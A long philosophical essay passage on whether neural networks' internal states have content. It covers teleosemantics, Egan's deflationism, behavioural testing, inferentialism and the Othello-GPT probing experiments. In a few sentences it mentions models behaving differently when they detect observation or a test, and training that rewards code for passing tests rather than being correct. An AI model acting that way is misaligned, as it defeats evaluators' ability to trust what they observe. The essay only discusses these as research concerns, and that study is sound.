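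The requirement of success relevance can't be applied until we know what counts as success. Harding has the experimenter choose the task, while teleosemantics derives it from history. According to *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an encyclopedia entry on these views, content depends at least partly on functions in the biologist's sense, and most supporters take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. The heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why animals still have them. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because it doesn't explain why animals still have hearts.

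Shea describes three processes that can stabilise a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour's outcomes help explain why the system still produces it. For example, animals that get food leave more descendants, so natural selection spreads the disposition to get it. An individual that gets food also survives longer, and its habits persist with it. An animal that learns from feedback repeats whatever has brought it food before. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of the same kind stabilised the behaviour in one of these ways. Shea also requires the system to reach the outcome robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances. The rat meets both conditions because it learned to go to a certain spot by finding food there and can reach that spot by many routes. A designer's intentions can also give an artefact a function.

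The standard example in this literature is a frog that snaps at flies. In a simplified version, a cell in the frog's eye fires when something small and dark moves past, and the frog's tongue shoots out to that spot. The frog will also snap at a pellet on a wire. If the strongest correlation determined what the cell represents, it would represent a small dark moving thing, since it responds to these more reliably than to food. The frog would then be making no mistake when it snapped at a pellet.

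Shea instead asks why there are frogs that snap. Earlier frogs survived because the things they caught were nutritious, and it didn't matter that those things were small and dark. Success is therefore catching something nutritious, and snapping at a pellet is an error. Jerry Fodor objected that if all the small dark things in the frogs' past were flies, natural selection could not distinguish the two properties. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that when two properties always occur together, only one of them may cause the outcome, just as aspirin cures a headache even if every pill that contains it is also red.

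The cell also tracks the pattern of light on the frog's retina, perhaps more closely than it tracks flies. But that correlation helps explain the frog's success at catching flies only because the pattern is a sign of a fly. For Shea, a correlation or correspondence fixes content only if it explains success directly, or in his term is *unmediated*. He accepts that this requirement doesn't decide between some contents, such as "fly" and "flying nutritious object".

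One objection to tying content to success is that errors can be useful. Christopher Peacocke imagines an animal that takes a predator 30 feet away to be only 20 feet away, so it runs faster and is more likely to survive. The animal seems to misjudge the distance. But if the animal's internal state is used only for running, and running at that speed was the best response to predators at 30 feet, then teleosemantics implies that the state means "30 feet" and is correct. Shea accepts this result for simple systems. He thinks a state can be usefully wrong in Peacocke's way only if it also has another use, such as aiming stones, which gives it the content "20 feet".

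### If Poland moved its capital

In a neural network, the obvious stabilising process is training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that few people hear about it at first, and that a language model isn't retrained after the move. When someone asks the model for the capital of Poland, it still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

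Williams argues that the model's training determines which of these is its task. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, throughout a huge body of text, and the procedure adjusts the network to make the correct one more likely. If the likeliest continuation is false, the procedure reinforces the falsehood. True continuations are often likely, but only their likelihood affects the adjustments, just as only nutrition affected the frogs' survival. For a model that has had no other training, "Warsaw" is still a success.

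Developers then train many models further (fine-tuning), often using *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to predict their preferences. Its scores serve as rewards for the language model. If the raters are looking for honest and helpful answers, a false answer tends to lose the comparison because it is false. Williams concludes that the tasks of such a model can include giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" is a failure.

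We cannot tell what a model's internal states represent just by knowing its task. A model that only predicts text might still represent real geography as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a text by somebody who is bad at geography, it might start from a country's true capital and then work out what that person would write. Or it might rely entirely on which words tend to occur together.

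Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using cases where geography and word statistics differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter could change the activations in one layer so that the relations among them fit the real capitals more closely, then change them to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. Better performance means more probable text for a model with only pre-training, and more truthful answers for one that has learned from human ratings. None of the experiments on places and colours that Williams reviews makes this comparison.

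The choice of measure could decide the result. If the experimenter moves the model's pairing for Australia from Sydney towards Canberra, more of its answers are likely to be true, and a test that scores truth will favour real geography. So we need to know whether training on human ratings makes truth the measure of success.

### Facts or human beliefs?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; revised final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world independently of anyone's interpretation if they meet two conditions. A state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for carrying that information.

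They think language models can meet the first condition because the people who wrote the training text were describing the world they live in. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know about only from what others have said or written.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions this can serve, such as describing the world accurately. They imagine developers who ask judges which of two answers contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and then adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. The adjustments favour internal states that help the model answer truthfully, which thereby acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function.

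They argue more tentatively that pre-training is sometimes enough. A situation can be described in many ways, so a network may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which tracks the board because this helps it to predict legal moves. They expect such cases only in limited domains. Othello is also unusual because the list of moves completely determines the board, so the board can never differ from what the text implies, whereas the capital of Poland can.

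*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, draws a different conclusion from teleosemantics. It argues that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. It adds that a system can deal competently with the world, and in particular can understand, without having states directed at the world. If so, we could not infer from a model's competence that its states represent the world.

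Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that language models derive their connection to the world from human raters. On this view, teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and it loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a more sweeping objection, arguing that fine-tuning, like pre-training, only trains a model to predict tokens. But this describes the form of the output and leaves out why it is rewarded. If two answers are equally fluent and a rater rejects one because it is false, the difference in truth explains the difference in reward.

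The argument about human beliefs is harder to answer, because raters can be wrong. If developers do train a model after Poland moves its capital, the answer that earns the reward will depend on how they train it.

| Training after the move | Answer that earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word in existing text | Warsaw |
| Ratings by people who have not heard the news | Warsaw |
| Ratings by people who look up the current capital | Kraków |
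| A program that compares answers with an old list | Warsaw |
| A program that compares answers with a current list | Kraków |

If the raters have not heard the news, their beliefs rather than the facts explain the reward. If they look up the capital, the reward does depend on the facts, but still through the raters' beliefs. Does this mean that the model's states can only represent beliefs?

Shea's examples suggest that whether fine-tuning redirects a model towards human beliefs depends on what its raters are there to do. He describes a child who learns to clap because a parent smiles. The clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, and nothing else has to be true for it to succeed. If ratings are like smiles, the model's function is to please its raters. But when a rat learns where to find food, the food also affects its learning only indirectly, through its senses and the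 reward signals in its brain. We do not conclude that the rat's function is to stimulate its own taste buds, because taste has the function of detecting food. Raters employed to check facts are more like the rat's sense of taste, while raters who choose whichever answer they like are more like the parent. The claim that fine-tuning has this effect is therefore convincing for some kinds of fine-tuning but probably too general.

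It is also less convincing for models that developers train by reinforcement on outcomes a program can check. A model that answers 408 when asked for 17 × 24 can earn its reward whether or not anyone has an opinion about the answer. If the task is to write code, a computer can run it, and the reward depends on the result. As the table shows, an automatic check can still reproduce a human mistake if somebody wrote the wrong answer in the list. Faulty code can also pass every test, in which case training has rewarded passing the tests rather than writing correct code. And success in arithmetic or programming does not give a model's states about Polish cities the function of tracking Polish cities.

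Robots come closer to the case of the rat. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the state of the robot's body and its actions. They argue that training selects at least some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot choose successful actions. On their view, even a model with a camera or a robot body needs the right learning history, without which a model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels. They also warn that a network's contents may not match human concepts, because its training and its conditions of success are so unlike ours.

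### Swampman

A famous objection to all these views is that history should not matter. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves exactly as the original person would, but he did not evolve and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, his internal states have no content.

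Similarly, suppose someone fills a neural network with random numbers that happen to match those of a trained language model exactly. The two networks process every question in the same way, but on the historical view only the trained one has states with content. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs from the random network because the original's training explains why the copy contains the numbers it does.

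Shea accepts that simple systems without a history have no content, and he argues that this is the right result. He imagines two reaching systems that arise by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If a random change made Catcher behave just like Misser, Shea argues, nothing about its present state could settle whether it was making mistakes or succeeding at something new. Without a history there is no difference between success and failure, so there is nothing for correct or incorrect representation to explain.

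On Shea's account, though, such a system can soon acquire content. Once it has learned from feedback, or has survived because of what it does, some outcomes begin to count as successes. He contrasts this with standard teleosemantics, on which a creature with no evolutionary history would lack content even after a lifetime of learning. He restricts his claim to simple systems and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the start. Landau and Keren think Shea's account suits AI better than purely evolutionary ones, because it allows learning and design to supply the history.

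Shea's reply is harder to accept for the accidental language model. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before people start using it, so the duplicate would not learn from its conversations. It might acquire content if people kept it running because its answers were useful, much as an animal persists because it gets food. But if they ran it for an afternoon and then deleted it, its states would never have had content, even though every probe and intervention would have given the same results as on the trained model. Shea's view therefore implies that such experiments cannot show that a network's states have content unless we also know how the network came to be the way it is.

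## The view that content comes from the interpreter, from behaviour or from social practice

Some philosophers go further than Shea and deny that a state has content of its own, whatever its history. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, holds that the people who explain a system supply the content of its states. Others hold that content comes from behaviour, or that representing anything depends on a practice of giving and assessing reasons.

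### Egan's deflationism

Egan sums up her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* in three claims in a Brains Blog precis. An internal state can represent something without standing in any special relation to it. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. And people always assign content for some purpose, to describe features of a system that do not themselves involve meaning. She calls such a description a *gloss*.

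Egan thinks that representational vehicles are real and cause behaviour, so she does not treat representations as fictions. She describes them with two functions. A *realisation function* groups a system's physical states into vehicles, ignoring differences that don't matter to how the system works. An *interpretation function* assigns each vehicle a content. In her simplest example, an adding machine, the states interpreted as 2 and 3 must together cause the state interpreted as 5, and the same must hold for other pairs of numbers.

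Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner finds its charging dock by subtraction. We assign the pair (2, 1) to one pattern of activations and (5, 5) to another. Together they cause a third pattern, to which we assign (3, 4), because (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4). The network therefore computes vector subtraction, and the pairs of numbers are the *mathematical contents* of the patterns. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes a theory of the same form about how people reach for objects, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from that of the target. A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course.

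Mathematical content doesn't depend on rooms or docks, since the same network could steer a crane and would still be subtracting. To explain how the robot gets home, we also need facts about its surroundings, which Egan calls the *ecological component* of the theory. In an ordinary living room, the first pattern varies with the robot's position and the second with the dock's, and the robot reaches the dock by moving so that the difference shrinks. The equation that Li and colleagues use to define a world model, φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, would express one of these facts.

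For Egan, the subtraction and the facts about the room are enough to explain the robot's success. We can add that the first pattern represents the robot as two metres from the window and one metre from the door. This is the pattern's *cognitive content*, and it belongs to the gloss. It connects the arithmetic to our original question of how the robot finds its way, and it helps us keep track of what each part of the network does. It also lets us describe mistakes. In front of the mirror, the network still subtracts accurately, but the robot misses the dock. On Egan's account, the pattern then misrepresents the robot's position, but only relative to the task we chose to explain, which is getting home.

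Egan argues that content depends on our purposes, using the example of an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate has states that vary with shadows, and this helps creatures there to see. A textbook for Earth would describe the mechanism as representing edges, but one for both planets might use "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Egan argues that nothing in nature favours the first description over the second, and that readers on Earth simply find "edge" easier to use.

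Egan treats the rat's place cells in the same way. William Bechtel had argued that neuroscientists were trying to find out what these cells represent. She replies that their real achievement was to discover when each cell fires and how its firing affects the rat's behaviour. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* defends the opposing view, that content plays an explanatory role in parts of the science.

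### Finding vehicles without contents

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists cannot identify vehicles without first assigning them contents. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something, such as a feature of an image, and provisionally treat the signals as representing it. They then revise both the content and their view of the vehicle. For example, they may decide that the timing of a cell's firing matters rather than its rate, or that a population of cells matters rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies argue that if content plays so large a part in identifying vehicles, it belongs to the theory. They expect Egan's position to become either realism about content or the view that vehicles, too, depend on our purposes. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, similarly argues that deflationist views either misdescribe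 scientific practice or turn into realism or eliminativism, which rejects representations altogether.

The objection also applies to artificial networks. Nobody can see a direction in activation space by inspecting the hardware. Researchers usually find one by training a probe on labels such as "collision" and "no collision", and different labels would give a different direction.

Egan answers in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that experimenters correlate neural activity with objective facts about the world, which constrain content but are not themselves content. A provisional content can guide the search for a vehicle without being an essential property of the vehicle. She adds that scientists want theories that still apply in environments where the original gloss would make no sense.

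This is a good answer about discovery. Once researchers have found a direction, they can write it down as a list of numbers and describe its effects on later layers without mentioning what it represents. But if asked why they chose this direction instead of a slightly tilted one, they will probably say that it correlates most closely with the robot's position. Egan can accept this because she counts such correlations as part of the theory. The remaining dispute is whether a correlation that the network uses is already a content.

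A reader of Egan's precis argued along related lines that anyone who sets out to explain how a frog catches prey has already interpreted what the frog is doing. Egan agreed that the question is posed in interpretive terms but denied that the answer has to be.

### Is the mathematics a gloss too?

Content can be a gloss only if the computation does not depend on it. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that the computation may depend on content. He considers an electronic gate that behaves as follows.

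| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| low | high | high |
| low | low | low |

If a high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR, because the output is true when at least one input is. If a low voltage stands for "true", it computes AND. Shagrir imagines connecting the gate to a mechanical arm with pressure sensors on its left and right. Connected one way, the arm moves when there is pressure on either side, and we would explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. Connected another way, the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides, and we would say that the gate computes AND. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent could account for the difference. In that case, the computation would be partly a gloss as well.

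In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that the two arms differ only in how voltages affect their movement, a causal fact, not a fact about meaning. Once we know how the gate responds to every voltage, there is nothing left to settle about the computation.

She seems right that the wiring is enough to predict the arm's movements. But if so, the label "OR" adds nothing to the wiring, just as, on her view, "position" adds nothing to the vacuum cleaner's network. She partly accepts this, since she writes in her precis that mathematical content, like all content, has a pragmatic rationale. Her two kinds of content therefore differ less than they first appeared to. Mathematical content is useful in more settings, but on her theory, only the causal structure is real.

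Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* illustrates the same problem with a device that adds 7 and 9 to get 16. We could equally say that the device takes the seventh and ninth US presidents and returns the sixteenth, Lincoln.

Facchin also argues that mathematical content sometimes fails to explain what a network does. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but confidently mislabel a copy that people can't distinguish from the original. Sometimes the two differ by a single pixel. Engineers knew what function these networks computed, yet such mistakes surprised them. Facchin concludes that explaining the mistakes requires cognitive content.

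The surprise is weak evidence for this conclusion, because people can know a function without working out all its consequences. Egan could treat the altered photograph like the mirror, as a case where the usual computation is not enough for the task. She would then need to say why a photograph that looks ordinary to us counts as abnormal for the network. Differences between the altered photographs and the training images might explain this.

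### Vague content

Orlandi (2026) raises a different objection in a review of Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*. Orlandi grants that no natural relation picks out exactly one content, but argues that a state may still represent something even if we cannot specify exactly what. Some descriptions of what it represents are also better than others. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but what it measures in a given case depends on the system it is part of.

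The vacuum cleaner's first pattern might represent the position of the robot's centre, its camera or its front bumper. These are a few centimetres apart, and there may be no fact about which one it represents. But a vague content can still be clearly false. If the pattern places the robot three metres too far into the room, it is wrong on all three interpretations.

Egan agrees that the facts limit our choices. She says we could not justify interpreting a state as representing share prices unless it tracked the market. But her list of candidate contents could also include "position, except in front of mirrors", and under that interpretation the robot makes no error. On her view, we exclude this candidate because we want to explain how the robot gets home. On Shea's view, the robot's history could exclude it if training rewarded the network for reaching the dock. Orlandi is right that vagueness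 alone does not make content depend on our purposes, but a realist still needs an account, such as Shea's, of what excludes the exception for mirrors.

Egan also compares assigning a content to measuring a temperature. When we say a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property that isn't a number. In the same way, when we say someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a state that causes certain behaviour and need not resemble a sentence. Orlandi replies that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe. A realist will ask why "it is raining" picks out the state that makes people reach for umbrellas, rather than one that makes them laugh, and will answer that the state really does represent rain.

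### Behaviour first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) focus on how anyone could establish that a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions, more than on what content is. Researchers often list the features of belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, and look for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede consider this method too fragile to support the conclusions people want to draw from it.

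Their main worry is that it cannot distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Michael Bratman. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Like her beliefs, what she accepts guides her actions and has to be reasonably consistent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe that sorts a fixed list of sentences into true and false will not reveal the difference.

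They share Herrmann and Levinstein's worry that a probe for truth may have found something that merely coincides with truth. Results also depend on how the data are labelled. In research on Othello-GPT, labelling the discs as black or white gives very different results from labelling them by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

Even an intervention may be hard to interpret on its own. In a paper on intentions, Williams considers a model that plans to end a line of verse with "hat" while the alternative "cat" still influences the line. He takes this as evidence that the model isn't really committed to "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback open while carrying out a plan, so we would need to see how the model behaves in other circumstances to judge whether it is committed.

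They take a lesson from research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals covering the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals came mainly from other fish, while prey produced signals covering only a small part of the body. Experiments with these localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

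As evidence, they want *severe tests*, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the feature in question. Researchers should run such tests while varying the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, its tools and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. To tell belief from acceptance, for example, an experimenter could change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed, and then do the reverse.

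Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues as an example of the approach. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the question, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result, and use it to decide how far to trust a model after a long conversation, without settling whether the model has beliefs.

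They acknowledge that models' reports about themselves are often misleading, that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. These concessions strengthen the case for examining models' internals. If one model is reliable and another behaves well only when it recognises a test, their internal states might reveal a difference that the tests may miss. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise think that access to a model's internals helps to make up for limited evidence about its behaviour.

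The criticism also applies more strongly to probes than to the interventions that Harding, and Geiger and colleagues, describe, because those interventions already measure behaviour. An experimenter could repeat them with different evidence and different stakes. Friedman and Duede would not object to this, since they expect internal methods to provide part of the explanation but not most of it.

We can run few tests of this kind on Othello-GPT because it only predicts moves. We cannot give it a reason to doubt its input or give its mistakes worse consequences. By this standard, the experiments on it could show that it tracks the board but not that it believes anything about the board.

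### Reasons and commitments

Friedman and Duede's tests would at least be evidence about the model, but on another view, no test of a model by itself could be enough. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains meaning through inference and the practice of giving and asking for reasons, a position called *inferentialism*. Someone who says that a square holds a black disc commits herself to denying that the square is empty, and others may ask what entitles her to the claim. Brandom calls keeping track of one another's commitments and entitlements *scorekeeping*. Inferentialists use this practice to explain representation, instead of using representations in people's heads to explain the practice.

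In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Chirimuuta shows how someone could reach a similar position by starting from Egan's. She follows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in separating the "space of reasons", where we justify claims, from the "space of causes", which science describes. If the rules of science allow only causes, scientists will not find content, but this is no evidence that content is unreal.

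Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies Brandom's ideas to language models. In his view, when a person talks to a model, only the person can hold anyone to a standard of correctness, and only people are accountable for what follows. The model produces sentences that others can use as reasons, but it does not undertake commitments by producing them. Experiments in which models report on their own internal states do not change this, and greater ability would not either. Fenoglio's criterion is having a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, so he says that no behavioural evidence could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

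Inferentialists could attribute content to AI systems more readily if they considered only which inferences a system draws. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) distinguishes Brandom's own "strong" inferentialism, which can include perceptual experience in inference, from "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves it out. The paper suggests that text-only models might fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, while models that also process images might fit the strong version. Fenoglio's requirement of accountability would exclude both kinds of model as they are now used.

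Othello-GPT does not meet his requirement either. Its internal state for a black disc affects the moves it predicts, but nobody can ask the network to justify that state. Training corrects its predictions, but the network cannot challenge or correct anyone else. When researchers say that the network represents a black disc, they, rather than the network, have made a claim and must defend it.

Animals are the obvious difficulty for inferentialism. Rats do not give reasons, yet Shea explains a rat's wrong route by a mistake in its map. An inferentialist has to explain the rat's behaviour in some other way or weaken the requirement to give reasons. Inferentialism is more convincing about assertion than about maps. A network could have an accurate internal map even if none of its outputs counted as an assertion. Fenoglio could still be right that people remain responsible for what they do with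 those outputs.

### Cognition without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree that a rat does not need content to find its food. They defend *radical enactivism*, on which basic cognition consists in an organism's interaction with its surroundings and does not involve content. Their central argument, which they call the hard problem of content, is that a state does not become capable of being true or false just because it varies with something in the world and evolution gave it the function of doing so. On Egan's account of the argument, a theorist can give up content, hope for a better natural explanation of it, or treat it as a basic ingredient of the world. Hutto and Myin give up content for basic cognition, while Egan proposes a fourth option, which is to keep content as a gloss.

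In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, Hutto and Myin reply that this concedes their point, because if content explains nothing, the main reason for crediting basic cognition with it disappears. Egan would still insist that the vehicles are real and the gloss is useful, but the two positions are very close on whether the states have content of their own.

Radical enactivists can accept that Othello-GPT's activations vary with the discs on the board and that editing the activations changes the predicted moves, but they deny that this makes the activations about the discs. A supporter of teleosemantics can answer that being about the discs consists in carrying information about them and having been selected by training for doing so. Hutto and Myin point out that neither the information nor the selection is content on its own, but this doesn't show that content requires something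 more than the two together.

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that enactivism and its main rivals, when they try to explain how representation first arises, rely on concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent. Deflationists face a version of the problem too, because they need to say what makes a system suitable for a gloss. Wu distinguishes a *statistical encoding*, which compresses regularities in training data, from a state that a system uses according to what the state is about. For a state of the second kind, an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just for an observer. Editing Othello-GPT's board state shows that the state affects the model's predictions, but does not test whether anything in the network treats a wrong board as a failure.

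### Do these views predict anything different?

If an experimenter edits Othello-GPT's activations to change a black disc to a white one, Egan, Fenoglio, and Hutto and Myin can all expect the same change in its predictions as a realist would. Their denials of content give them no reason to expect different behaviour from the network. Fenoglio intends this, because his criterion concerns the network's place among people.

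If sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, regularly found the same directions as probes trained on labels, this would support Egan's claim that vehicles do not depend on contents, against Mace and Roskies's objection. If researchers could find the right directions only by using labels, the objection would be stronger, although Egan could still say that the labels were placeholders.

Friedman and Duede's position yields a clearer prediction, that some internal states that pass for beliefs when tested on a fixed set of sentences will behave more like acceptances when the evidence or the stakes change. Anyone who took the original probe results to establish belief would have to deny this, and experimenters could find out who is right. A realist about content could accept either result, because a state can represent something without being a belief.

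## Does the network use what a probe can read?

Experiments on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, test both what probes can read from its activations and whether the network uses that information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built the network and ran the first of these experiments in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Three of them later wrote the definition of a world model in terms of g and φ₁.

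### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times.

Li and colleagues letter the rows A to H from the top and number the columns 1 to 8. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White now has only E4 and can reply at C4 (trapping D4), C6 (trapping D5) or E6 (trapping E5). The written record so far is just "C5", so anyone who works out these replies from it has to realise that D5 has changed colour.

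Li and colleagues generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, and trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in each game. They gave it no board and no rules. The names of the squares were arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a second version, trained on human championship games, the rate was 5.17%.

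Memorising whole games would not explain this result. In another experiment, the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened at C5, about a quarter of the possible games. A network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had not been trained on.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained linear probes and nonlinear probes (small networks with one hidden layer) to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the error rates at the best layer of the probed network. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

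| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A powerful enough probe could produce the nonlinear result even if the network had no model of the game. The list of moves determines the board, so the probe could recover the moves from the activations and work out the board using its own model of the game.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from a language model's activations. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as type 17 and "run" as type 4. The language model cannot have computed these labels, because the researchers had only just made them up. A probe that gets them right must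 have memorised which label goes with which word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on a control task with random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes seemed equally good on parts of speech, but the control task showed that the nonlinear one could learn almost any labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats low selectivity as a reason to doubt that a probe has found the property it was trained to detect.

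By this standard, we should be wary of a nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT. The probe's 25% error rate on the untrained network is somewhat reassuring. That network's activations also preserve information about the moves, so if the probe could work out the board from the moves, we might expect it to make fewer errors there. But training might have made the moves easier to recover without producing a representation of the board. And even a perfectly selective probe would not show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

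### Changing one disc

Editing the activations can address both doubts, because the network's later layers don't receive the probe's output. If an edit that changes the board the probe reads also changes the predicted moves to match, the activations must have contained something board-like that the later layers use. Li and colleagues made edits of this kind.

1. They ran the network on part of a game and used the probe to read the board, B.
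2. They chose one square and a new state for it, which gave a target board, B′.
3. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations for the latest move, in small steps, until the probe read B′.
4. They let the network compute its next layer, made the same change there, and continued to the last layer.
5. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on B′.

Each small step in the third stage follows a formula:

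x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the pattern of activations, p(x) is the board the probe reads from it, and L measures how far that reading is from B′. The derivative gives the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting α times the derivative, for a small α, brings the reading closer to B′.

The fourth stage is necessary because the later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which the edit does not change. In one case, the researchers changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe read the original colour again one layer later. The change lasted once they repeated it in later layers. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board, but too little computation remained for the predicted moves to change.

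Suppose Black opens at C5 and an experimenter then edits the state for D5 from black to white.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the state for D5 | D5 holds a black disc | D5 holds a white disc |
| Legal moves for White on that board | C4, C6, E6 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

Before the edit, the content explains why the network predicts C6, where White would trap the black disc on D5. After the edit, the content has a white disc on D5 instead, so C6 should disappear from the predictions. White could also use that disc as the far end of a line, trapping C5 from B5, D4 from D3 and E5 from F5. B5, D3 and F5 should therefore appear, although all three are illegal in the actual game. Merely damaging the activations would be very unlikely to produce exactly these changes.

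To score an edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on B′, took that many of the network's top predictions, and added the number of legal moves missing from them to the number of illegal moves among them. In the example, the score would be between 2 and 6 if the edit had no effect on the predictions, and 0 if they matched B′ perfectly. They tested 1,000 cases with boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 with boards that cannot.

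| Target board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every wrong prediction counts twice, once for the illegal move and once for the legal move it displaced. An average of 0.12 therefore means about 60 wrong predictions in 1,000 cases, compared with 1,340 without the edit.

To predict the right moves on an unreachable board, the network has to apply something like the rules to a combination of discs that it cannot have met in training. The edited board in the example is unreachable because it has three black discs and two white, while the first move always flips exactly one disc and leaves four black and one white. When B′ is reachable, the edit might merely make the activations resemble those from another game that leads to B′, and the network might have learned which moves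 usually follow in such games. The unreachable boards rule out this explanation because no game leads to them.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares mattered to a prediction. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. For White's reply at C6, these would be D5 and E4. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy.

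### "Mine" and "theirs"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was right about 75% of the time. When discs were instead labelled "mine" if they belonged to the player to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, a linear probe for mine, yours and empty was right up to 99.6% of the time, slightly better than the best nonlinear probe for colour.

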